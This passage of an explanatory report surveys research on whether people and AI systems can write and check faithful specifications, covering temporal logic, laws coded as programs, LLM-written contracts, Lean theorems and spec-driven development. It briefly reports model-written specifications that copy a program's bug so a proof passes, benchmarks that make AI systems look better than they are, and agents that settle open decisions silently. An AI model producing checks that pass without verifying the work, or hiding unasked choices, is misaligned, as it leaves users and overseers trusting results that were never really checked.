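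- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

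People leaned towards answering that a specification was valid. Most of their answers were right when it was valid, but most were wrong when it allowed the blue team to lose, and the effect was large. Wrongly approving a specification is the worse kind of error for safety, because the approved rule permits the outcome the person was supposed to prevent.

Familiarity with formal methods was only weakly correlated with the score (a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be perfect). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and their confidence was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong. The others were slightly more confident in their correct answers, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

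Siu and colleagues showed the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, an indented version with English in place of the symbols, and a decision tree. Participants liked the English version best, and several commented on how much it helped to see what the symbols meant. But the format had no measurable effect on their accuracy. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect either, though all the formulas were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols).

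### Why English didn't help

If unfamiliar symbols were the main obstacle, the English version should have removed it. The result suggests that the hard part is working out what a specification allows. Take an invented specification for the game:

```
always(not touching_red) and eventually(at_flag)
```

A reader may picture the blue robot avoiding the red ones, taking the flag and carrying it home, which satisfies the formula and wins. But a robot that walks to the flag and stays there also satisfies the formula, and it never wins. One such plan is enough to make the specification invalid, but the reader has to look for it. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped after finding one winning plan, which would also explain why they called so many specifications valid.

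On this account, plain prose should cause the same trouble, because "Avoid the red robots and get to the flag" permits the same useless plan, and a reader could easily overlook it. The English in the experiment translated the formula phrase by phrase, so nobody tested how people would do with a well-written paragraph. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that formulas aren't easy to check, but it can't show that they are harder to check than ordinary instructions. With a formula, a computer can at least search for a losing plan and show it to the reader.

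Participants also had an advantage over most people who check a specification, because they knew exactly what they wanted. The goal was to win, and the rules defined winning. The shop owner who approves a rule about "active customers" must work out what the rule permits and also decide what the right result would be. But the participants were new to the task and had little at stake beyond a payment of up to $50. Siu and colleagues decline to use their figures to predict how well operators with training would check real robots.

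Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 in which researchers claimed that formal specifications, such as those written in temporal logic, make AI systems interpretable. Three of the papers cited relevant social science. In none of the 25 had the researchers asked anyone but themselves to interpret a formula.

Siu and colleagues summarise older experiments on Z, a notation based on set theory that describes a system's states and the operations that change them. In the 1990s, Vinter and others found that computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on the shortcuts of everyday reasoning. For instance, they treated a case as relevant to a rule because it contained the same words, whether or not the rule applied. They used these shortcuts especially when a formula mentioned real-world things, as nearly all useful requirements do. Years of experience predicted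 accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses taught people to read the notation but not to interpret it correctly.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer reported better results in 2014 with students taking a course on specification. The students were right 89% of the time about what symbols meant, 79% about logical implications and 63% about operations with incomplete definitions. They were less accurate on questions about consequences than on questions about vocabulary, which is consistent with the results from the capture-the-flag game.

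### Speed limits and copyright

All these experiments used exercises with a known right answer. Laws are a harder and more realistic source of requirements, and several research groups have had people independently turn the same law into code.

Programmers can turn even a seemingly clear rule, such as a speed limit, into programs that give very different results. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed limits and a car's recorded speed over an hour-long commute, and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability* reports that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every measurement above the limit.

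Much of the spread depends on what counts as one offence. If a car is over the limit for ten minutes and a sensor records its speed every second, the driver may have committed one offence or 600. Lawmakers had never needed to settle this, because a police officer with a speed gun takes only a few readings. Some of the spread also came from differences in the programmers' instructions. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), one group had to implement the letter of the law, while others had a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed.

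When the programmers were asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their programs, they all said no except one, who would have agreed if she could add a secret exemption for herself (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that legislators write such laws on the unstated assumption that the police will be lenient. A program that enforces every word of the law can therefore follow the text and still not do what the legislators, or anyone else, wanted.

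Copyright law requires much more interpretation. In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), three legally trained research assistants each coded parts of the Australian Copyright Act in a logic with built-in operators for obligations, permissions and exceptions. They first defined basic terms, such as "is a computer program", and then combined them into if-then rules. They worked alone in the first week. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours to agree on a list of terms, and then coded different sections of the Act alone.

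Witt and colleagues measured the similarity between two coders as

similarity = (number of shared items) / (average number of items per coder)

If one coder wrote 60 terms and the other 40, and they had ten in common, the similarity would be 10/50, or 20%. These are the averages over the three pairs of coders:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
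| Terms, after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

In the first week, no two coders wrote an identical rule. Tidying removed superficial differences, such as capital letters, verb tenses and words like "the", and corrected some badly structured rules. Even after this, most of the rules from the second week didn't match.

The low figures exaggerate the disagreement because the measure compares strings of characters rather than meanings. Two coders encoded a right that applies to literary works "other than a computer program". One wrote a single rule with "not a computer program" among its conditions. The other wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs, and a statement that the exception overrides the rule. Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound, but the comparison counts them as different. The coders also differed in how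 finely they split the text. For the exception covering research and study, one used a single term where another used eight.

The meeting seems to have helped a great deal with the terms, which the coders could copy from the agreed list, but much less with the rules. The experiment had only three people and used different sections each week, so it can't establish how much of the change the meeting caused. It does suggest that people with a shared vocabulary, which an ontology also provides, can still combine the words in many different ways.

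Some of the coders' differences were real disagreements about the law, caused by vague words, sentences with two possible structures and links to other parts of the Act. Witt and colleagues therefore want lawyers to check the code against how courts read the statute. They warn that even tidying a rule to suit the programming language can accidentally change its meaning. The lawyers may need help with this checking, because legal experts are unlikely to know the notation, as Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos point out in work on European data-protection law. In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) note that recent research has questioned the earlier view that coding law is largely literal translation.

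Such mistakes can be very expensive. Witt and colleagues cite "robodebt", an automated Australian system that contained legal errors and claimed hundreds of thousands of welfare debts that people didn't owe. A class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

### Fifteen versions of a bankruptcy law

To find out whether two programs agree, it is better to run them on the same cases than to compare their wording. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) did this with programs from 15 teams, each of which turned the same short passage of US bankruptcy law into an online advice tool. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Although the teams wrote ordinary software rather than logical formulas, they still had to turn prose into exact rules.

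The passage lists debts that a person still owes after bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, child support and other family payments, and certain student debts unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts disagree about what undue hardship means, but they all agree that each debt must be considered separately, so someone with both child support and student debt needs an answer about each.

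Only two of the 15 tools got this undisputed part right. One came from a team of computer scientists and the other from a mixed team, so adding a law student did not clearly reduce errors. Several teams believed people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. Other teams built tools that ended the questions as soon as a user mentioned child support, so that user would never learn that their student debt might be forgiven.

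The law students mostly understood the passage, and the errors arose when they explained it to the programmers. Five of the six mixed teams wrote an outline or drew a flowchart for the programmer to follow. These plans often left out what to do about a person with several kinds of debt, so the programmers had to guess. The programmers tended to follow the written plan even when their partner later corrected it aloud. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool.

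Legal training made more of a difference to how teams handled the vague phrase "undue hardship". None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised it as ambiguous, and six of them just repeated the words to the user. Five of the six mixed teams used a stricter form of the tests that courts apply, which would discourage some debtors with a good case. The sixth referred users to a lawyer.

No team noticed the errors in its own tool, and the computer scientists in particular were overconfident. The participants were students who worked for less than five hours, under conditions that Escher and colleagues compare to a hackathon or a small nonprofit project. A company that has refined its tax software for decades would presumably do better.

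The two teams that succeeded put more effort into checking what the passage meant. In the team of computer scientists, the partners first disagreed about whether the types of debt were connected, then one looked it up and persuaded the other. In the mixed team, the law student kept returning to the text, read court decisions aloud and had the programmer explain how the program's files worked together. The programmer asked about the cases, and the answers changed the design. By the end, the law student was writing the instructions in pseudo-code, with an explicit branch for each answer a user might give.

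## Can AI systems turn a request into a faithful formal specification?

Researchers who knew temporal logic got more than a quarter of their short formulas wrong. An AI system could instead write the formulas and leave people only to approve them. Lahiri uses the term *intent formalization* for automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. The goal is a *faithful specification*, which allows the behaviours its author intended and no others.

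The proposal covers four kinds of specification:

| Kind | What it contains | What a machine can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The right output for one input | The program is right on that input |
| Code contract | A condition on every output | The program keeps to the condition each time it runs, or reports a violation |
| Logical contract | A condition written for a proof tool | The program meets the condition on every possible input |
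| Domain-specific language | A complete description, in a notation for one kind of task | Software can generate a program that matches the description |

The two lines of Python about removing duplicates were a code contract. Tests and code contracts work in any common programming language, so a team can start with a few tests and add stronger conditions where a mistake would be serious. Lahiri contrasts all four with prose specification files, which some teams write for coding agents and which no program can check.

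AI systems have successfully translated some demanding technical prose into formal specifications. In a system called 3DGen, AI agents translated the prose standards for network messages into a domain-specific language, using generated tests as feedback. A verified compiler then turned the result into verified programs that read those messages, covering 20 standard formats so far. But engineers wrote those standards for other engineers to implement, so the standards are written far more carefully than a typical request.

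Results for contracts are more modest. Language models wrote postconditions from descriptions of what the code should do, and these caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of bugs from large Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed. That is useful for a check that takes little effort.

According to Lahiri, the main difficulty is that only the user can say whether a specification is right. A developer can test code against its specification, but can check the specification only against what the user has in mind.

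### How to test a specification

Lahiri's partial solution is to let tests stand in for the user. A specification is *sound* with respect to a set of tests if it accepts the right output in every one of them. It is *complete* to the extent that it rejects wrong outputs. To measure this, software alters the right outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

completeness = (altered outputs rejected) / (altered outputs tried)

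A specification's soundness and completeness resemble an ontology's coverage and precision. An unsound specification forbids something the user wants, and an incomplete one allows something the user doesn't want.

Lahiri gives the example of a program that returns the common elements of two lists, *a* and *b*. GPT-4 wrote a specification for it that amounts to two rules:

```
If x is in the result, then x is in both a and b.
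No element appears twice in the result.
```

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". It is too weak, because it doesn't require the result to contain every common element. An empty list satisfies both rules whatever the inputs are. The repair is to replace "if ... then" with "if and only if", so that *x* is in the result exactly when it is in both lists. Suppose that *a* is [1, 2, 3] and *b* is [2, 3, 4], and take four altered outputs:

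| Output | One-way rule | Two-way rule |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (right) | accepts | accepts |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [2, 3, 4] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejects | rejects |

Both versions are sound on this test, but the one-way version has a completeness of 2/4 and the two-way version 4/4. In the full evaluation, such automatic measures also exposed three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that the human reviewers had missed.

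The scores depend on what the tests cover. A user might want to keep repeated elements, so that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. The two-way version rules out that output, but it would still get perfect scores on any set of tests without repeated elements. Someone would have to think of testing repeats to discover that the specification is wrong for this user, even though it is faithful for one who wants duplicates removed.

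### When the code is already wrong

A coding agent often writes the program first, and a model then has to write a specification to check it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when that program may contain a mistake. They collected 1,403 short C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems; 500 programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers.

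Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro the prose requirement and one program, without telling them whether the program was correct. They turned off the models' thinking mode to get concise answers. The models wrote specifications in ACSL, a notation for conditions on C programs, and the tool Frama-C tried to prove that each program met its specification.

For a wrong program, a faithful specification should make the proof fail, since it describes what the program ought to do and the program does something else. But a proof can also fail because the specification is wrong too, or because the tool gives up. Wang and colleagues therefore ran each specification on up to 40 contest tests to see whether it accepted right results and rejected wrong ones. These are the outcomes for the 903 wrong programs:

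| Outcome | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof failed, specification faithful | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Proof failed, specification also wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Proof passed, specification copied the bug | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Proof passed, specification too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Hard to classify | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Not valid ACSL | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Each model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. GPT-5.5's true share is probably higher, because it tended to write elaborate specifications that the automatic classification couldn't handle. In a sample of 50 of its specifications, human reviewers judged 15 to be faithful, while the automatic method found only seven. If every unclassified case were faithful, GPT-5.5's share would be 60%. Newer models with reasoning enabled would presumably do better as well. But contest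 problems come with much more detailed requirements than most people write.

When a wrong program passed, the specification had more often copied the bug (111 cases) than been too weak to notice it (74 cases). One of the contest problems shows how copying happens. It describes a figure that starts as a single cell and grows at each step by all the cells that touch its sides, and it asks how many cells there are at step *n*. A correct program consists of one formula:

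2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1

When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it wrote a specification requiring the result to equal 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1, and Frama-C proved at once that the program met it. This proof shows only that the program returns what its one line computes. If the programmer had mistakenly typed + 2 instead of + 1, a specification written the same way would also contain + 2, and the proof would still pass.

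When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, its specification described how the figure grows, with *c*(1) = 1 and *c*(*n*) = *c*(*n* − 1) + 4(*n* − 1). This is closer to the problem and would expose the + 2, but Frama-C couldn't prove that the two formulas always agree, so the better specification failed on a correct program. The same happened on a larger scale, where GPT-5.5's specifications passed for 36.6% of the correct programs when it was given only the code, but for 25.2% when it was also given the requirement. A developer who chose the method with the most successful proofs would therefore choose the one that leaves out the user's requirement.

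The study's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a passed proof is worth. The table compares how often correct and wrong programs passed when models saw both the requirement and the code:

| Model | Correct programs passed | Wrong programs passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 2.0 |

By Bayes' rule,

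odds that the program is correct after a pass = odds before × ratio

If half of all programs are correct, about 13% of those that pass with a GPT-5.5 specification are wrong, compared with about 39% of those that pass with a GPT-5.4-mini specification. A pass is decent evidence of correctness with the stronger model and weak evidence with the smaller one. Both fall far short of the certainty people expect from a proof, because the proof shows only that the program meets the specification.

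Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, which has the model reason through the program in ordinary prose and then judge whether it meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt scored 0.91 on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, while the formal method scored 0.26. The gap partly reflects stricter scoring, because the formal method got credit for rejecting a wrong program only if its specification was also faithful. If only the verdicts are counted, the formal method scores about 0.61 with GPT-5.5, based on the figures in the table above, which is still well below the prose method.

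One remedy is to have the model work out the conditions from the requirement before it sees the code. This raised GPT-5.5's count of faithful specifications from 235 to 256 but slightly lowered the other two models' counts. Adding rounds of repair with feedback from Frama-C raised the three models' average from 25.0% to 29.5%, though GPT-5.5's count fell to 251. Wang and colleagues suspect that repeated repair can make a specification more like the faulty code.

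### Specifications of whole systems

Models may find it harder to describe a system of many interacting computers than a single function. Engineers at Amazon and Microsoft describe such systems in TLA+, a notation based on temporal logic and set theory. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) gave models the English comments from 26 existing specifications and asked them to write the formal text. A parser then checked the grammar, and a model checker, which explores the states a system can reach, checked the behaviour.

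In a test of 25 open models with four prompting methods, at best 26.6% of the specifications had correct grammar, and 8.6% passed the model checker. All the passes came from one method, which led the model through the parts of a specification in turn.

The zeros for the other three methods are weak evidence about the models, because Bisharat and colleagues attribute 97% to 99% of those failures to the test set-up. For example, the checker couldn't find files that a specification referred to. Many failures under the successful method were also superficial. Over 243 of its 650 files lacked the row of equals signs that must end a TLA+ module, a mistake that constrained decoding would prevent.

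Stronger models did better. GPT-5 wrote grammatically correct specifications in all 26 cases and passed the model checker in seven, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the grammar right in 24 and passed in three. Both were tested with only one method, which was among the three affected by the set-up problems, so their scores may be too low. Both models date from 2025. A specification that passes can still be unfaithful to the request, because a model checker can confirm that the system described has certain properties, but a description of the wrong system may have them too.

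### Asking the user about examples

If only the user can validate a specification, the practical question is what to ask. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, asks about single examples, chosen to expose disagreements. It works like this:

1. The user types a request, such as "Find the shared elements from two lists."
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several possible tests.
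3. TiCoder gives priority to inputs on which the candidates disagree. For [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some return [2] and others [2, 2].
4. It shows the user one of these outputs, say [2, 2], and asks whether it is right. The user can answer yes, no or undefined.
5. It runs the candidates, discards those that conflict with the answer, ranks the rest and asks again if necessary.

A user who answers "no" to [2, 2] has said that repeats should be removed, perhaps without having thought about repeats before. The approved tests also stay with the program, where they can catch later changes that break the agreed behaviour.

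In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder, and most preferred it. The gain is large for a few yes-or-no answers, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems. Finding the important disagreements in a large program would take far more candidates, which Lahiri lists as an open problem.

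A more basic weakness of TiCoder is that it can ask only about interpretations that at least one candidate program implements. Richter and Papadakis found that models often repeat a single wrong interpretation. If a user wants every copy of a duplicated item removed, but every candidate keeps one copy, TiCoder won't ask which behavior the user wants.

Still, examples are easier to judge than rules. To judge a rule, people have to imagine everything it allows, as in the capture-the-flag experiment. The shop owner could easily say whether Anna Novak should get the mailing, even if they would never notice the problem in a definition of "active customer". But many possible rules would fit a handful of such answers.

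*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a system that checks AI-written code for Ansible, a language for setting up computers remotely. The user first confirms a version of the request written in a formal language designed to read like English, and the software then checks the code against it. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%.

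The checker can find mistakes that most users would miss. In one task, the code had to replace the line in a settings file that began with a certain name. Some AI-written versions searched for the name without the equals sign after it, so they could also overwrite other settings whose names started with that name.

Those percentages measure how well the software compares code with the formal query, and they assume that the query is right. Even a correct query may be incomplete. If *U* is the set of programs the user would accept and *S* the set that the query allows, Councilman and colleagues expect that

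*U* ⊆ *S*

so every acceptable program passes, but some unacceptable ones may pass as well. Their example is a request to create a file at a certain location, which leaves out the file's contents, its owner and who may read it. The user may know all of these, but no checker can find them in the request.

### What a checked theorem establishes

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to get a formal statement right, because mathematicians usually know exactly what they want to prove and the statement is often only a few lines long. Many of them now use Lean, a programming language in which both a theorem and its proof are code. AI systems now write Lean proofs in large numbers, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended theorem, because Lean checks only the proof.

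The Xena Project is a blog about learning Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. In slightly simplified notation, the attempted statement is:

```
for all natural numbers a, b, c, n:
  if n >= 3 then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, but nobody can prove it, and trying to would soon reveal the problem.

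Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous, because the proof goes through. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates both kinds with a standard theorem, that a continuous function on a compact set (such as an interval that includes its endpoints) has a highest value somewhere on the set. A translator who forgets to require that the set contain at least one point gets a false statement. One who muddles the order of "for every" and "there exists" can get this:

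```
for every y in the set, there is an x in the set with f(y) <= f(x)
```

This is true of any function, since one can choose *x* to be *y*. A proof of it would be valid but would have nothing to do with highest values. In a pilot study on graduate-level mathematics, 19% of the statements from a leading automatic translator differed in some way in meaning from the originals.

People make the same mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of open problems written in Lean and sorts its faulty statements by cause. About 35% came from Lean's conventions, such as its treatment of zero and its rule that subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so that 2 − 3 = 0. Others were missing brackets or a condition from the original text. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that 16 problems in a widely used set of test questions had no solution as written. Other problems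 in the set were easier in Lean than in the original, which would make an AI system that solved them look better than it was.

Sometimes the Lean statement matches the text, but the text itself is wrong. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, proved the Lean statement of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online list. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on a forum for Lean users, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone familiar with the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

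Thomas Bloom explained that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and that Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appears in two collections from 1997. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Terence Tao noted Erdős had left out a key condition, which made the problem follow from a known result. Bloom thought it possible that Erdős had meant the harder version and had written it down wrongly. If so, the formal statement matched what Erdős wrote but not what he meant, and it took people who knew the earlier literature to notice.

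The Lean code attached to a paper can also cover less than a reader assumes. Of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, a question open since 1960, has one of the paper's corollaries as its main result. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything.

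A formal proof can also differ from the prose proof it accompanies. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can blow up. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof in the prose paper. This mismatch doesn't count against the theorem, because one valid Lean proof of the right statement is enough, but it means that the Lean check doesn't verify the argument human readers will study.

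They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. No program can decide even that, so no translator can be perfect for every possible text. Only experiments can show how often a translator goes wrong on ordinary papers.

### Who checks the statement?

Expert readers catch many of these errors, and the skill need not take long to learn. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), a mathematician with little programming experience says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to later check that his own papers were correctly formalised. This is more encouraging than the experiments on temporal logic, but it is one person's account, and he was checking his own theorems.

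A formal statement is much harder to read when it depends on many definitions. Lean's main library, Mathlib, supplies definitions that experts have checked, much as a good ontology would, but some statements need terms that Mathlib lacks. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on around 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully.

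According to Xena, the existence of the proof is by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. This reasoning is sensible for a theorem that gives a complete list of groups, because if one group were defined wrongly, the theorem would probably be false and so impossible to prove. It wouldn't work for the muddled theorem about highest values, which is easy to prove because it is stated wrongly.

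AI systems can also help check formal specifications. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from a leading journal that people translated into Lean and reviewed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 then searched the translations for errors and found mistakes in 11 that the reviewers had missed. In seven more cases, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers confirmed and fixed the errors before releasing the collection, and nobody has reported another since. By October 2026, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 theorems.

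These models did much better at finding unfaithful statements than the models in Wang and colleagues' study did at writing faithful ones. The auditing models were newer, ran at their highest effort settings, and had a published theorem to compare with the code. Lahiri distinguishes translating a complete text, such as that theorem, from intent formalization, which starts from an incomplete request. An AI auditor could compare a formal definition of "active customer" with the shop owner's email, but if the email didn't mention returns, the auditor would have to ask the owner about them.

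## What happens when software teams write specifications for AI agents?

Companies have always written most software specifications in ordinary prose for programmers to read, not in a formal language. Researchers in *requirements engineering*, the study of how to determine and record what a system should do, have spent decades trying to make that prose clearer. Their results matter again because many teams now give the same kind of document to a coding agent.

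### A pattern for each requirement

In 2009, Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues at the engine maker Rolls-Royce proposed five sentence patterns in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*. They wanted something that engineers could use without learning a formal notation. For the shop, the five patterns might give:

```
The shop system shall record every refund.
When the warehouse accepts a return, the shop system shall refund the order.
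While a payment is in dispute, the shop system shall withhold any refund.
If the customer's card has expired, then the shop system shall offer credit.
Where the shop sells gift cards, the shop system shall accept them.
```

A requirement without a keyword always applies. "When" introduces an event, "while" a state and "where" an optional feature. "If ... then" introduces a failure or other unwanted situation. Mavin and colleagues gave unwanted situations their own pattern because, in their experience, early requirements often leave them out.

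Suppose the owner's first attempt is "Refunds should be prompt when things come back." To fit this into a pattern, the owner has to choose the event that triggers the refund. It could be the customer posting the parcel, the parcel arriving, or someone in the warehouse checking the lamp and accepting it. The owner also has to name the system that acts. The result might be:

```
When the warehouse accepts a return, the shop system shall promptly
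refund the order.
```

This is an improvement, but "promptly" is as vague as before, and the pattern doesn't require anyone to replace it with "within two working days". It's still unclear whether "refund the order" includes the delivery charge, and the owner still has to think of the expired card.

Mavin and colleagues tried the patterns on part of a European regulation for aircraft engines. They turned 36 long requirements into 47 shorter ones and counted eight kinds of fault before and after. Five kinds disappeared: overcomplicated requirements, duplicates, untestable requirements, omissions, and instructions about how to build the system. Ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness became less common but remained. For example, one rewritten requirement still forbids "unacceptable" oscillations in thrust. Mavin and colleagues warn against trusting the result for omissions, because they could not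 know what else was missing.

The test was small, and the researchers adjusted the patterns to suit the text as they went. The company's certification expert helped with the rewriting, so some of the improvement probably came from expert knowledge. Rewriting can also change what a requirement covers. One original requirement covers changes of control mode caused by a fault, but the EARS version covers every change of mode.

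### How much harm does ambiguity do?

The evidence that ambiguous requirements damage projects is surprisingly weak. In *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, de Bruijn and Dekkers (2010) studied a Dutch data-processing system that took over 40,000 hours of work instead of the planned 10,000. The project failed after independent testers found more than 100 serious problems, many of which the contractor blamed on ambiguous requirements.

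The requirements were ambiguous. Three experienced professionals wrote down how they understood 102 of them, and all three agreed on only 36. But when de Bruijn and Dekkers traced 40 of the most serious problems to their causes, they blamed ambiguity for just one. That requirement asked for batch processing to finish "within a reasonable time frame", and the testers found the processing too slow. Fixing this took about 550 hours, or 2% of the overrun.

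The same data do show a problem with underspecification. In at least 14 of the 40 cases, de Bruijn and Dekkers found no written requirement for the behaviour the testers wanted. The contractor had accepted nine of these as bugs without much discussion because the complaints seemed reasonable. Wording the existing requirements more precisely wouldn't have solved this problem.

One project isn't enough evidence, but a later comparison of 40 industrial projects also found no correlation between the ambiguity of a project's requirements and its success. Ambiguity didn't lead to more defects in testing either.

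The likely explanation is that developers ask questions and use what they know about the situation. In the Dutch project, the contractor realised from the start that the requirements were unclear and spent 180 hours on workshops with the customer. De Bruijn and Dekkers repeat an older warning that the greatest danger is "unconscious disambiguation", in which a reader settles on one meaning without noticing the others. They suspect that ambiguity does more harm in a document that looks well written, because nobody thinks to question it.

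### A reader that may not ask

A vague specification is riskier when the reader is an AI agent instead of a person. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out that a colleague asked to make a database query "fast" will probably want to know how fast, while an agent may choose a speed itself and return code that looks right. One developer they interviewed complained that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". Another team writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

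Agents do sometimes ask questions. One interviewee expected an agent to ask what to do when something fails, and Claudino and colleagues cite research in which whether agents asked depended on the model, the prompt and the agent's setup. So a team can recover some of the protection by telling the agent to ask, but shouldn't assume that it will.

Agents also lack some of the context that developers use. In *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, Breaux and Singhal (2026) discuss *tacit knowledge*, which people have but don't mention, often because they don't realise they have it. Nobody has written it down, so a model is unlikely to have learned it from its training data. A programmer who has worked with the shop for years may know that the owner always refunds the delivery charge to regular customers, but an agent may not find this anywhere in the shop's code.

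On the other hand, agents make mistakes much faster to correct. If an agent can rewrite a feature in ten minutes, fixing a misreading takes far less than 550 hours once someone notices it. Unnoticed misreadings are still as harmful as ever. Agents also now draft many specifications themselves, and because the prose is fluent and well organised, teams may be especially likely to overlook its ambiguities.

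### Spec-driven development

In *spec-driven development*, people and agents write a specification before the agent writes code. Amazon's Kiro creates separate files for the requirements, design and task list. GitHub's Spec Kit divides the work similarly, into stages called specify, plan, tasks and implement. The files stay with the project, so other people and later agents can read them, whereas instructions typed into a chat are usually lost when the session ends.

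Most of these specifications are structured prose. A third popular tool, OpenSpec, uses headings, the word "SHALL" and short scenarios. A requirement for the shop could look like this:

```
### Requirement: Refund returned orders
The shop system SHALL refund an order when the warehouse accepts its return.

#### Scenario: expired card
GIVEN an order paid for with a card that has since expired
WHEN the warehouse accepts the return
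THEN the shop system offers store credit
```

A program can check that the headings and keywords are present, but it can't check the code against these sentences until someone, usually an agent, turns the scenario into a test. This makes the method much less strict than the machine-checkable specifications that AI systems can also write, and much easier to adopt.

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of how developers use this approach. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for it, and read discussions on Reddit. They also collected SpecMine, a set of 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public repositories (a repository stores a project's code and documents). Developers added 92% of the files in 2026. For closer analysis, the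 team selected 266 popular repositories in regular use.

### Clearer intent, at a price

Some of the practitioners said working on a specification helped them find out what they wanted. Typically the agent asked questions and wrote a draft, and the person read and corrected it. One tool maker said writing a specification "clarifies the objective even to yourself". The draft also showed how the agent had understood the request and which decisions were still open. But people kept changing their minds as they saw the software take shape, and some who had only a vague idea preferred to build a prototype first.

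Most practitioners also found that agents became more reliable. They couldn't tell how much of this was due to the specifications, because the models were improving at the same time. One team on Reddit reported that the method took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens. After months of use, the team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

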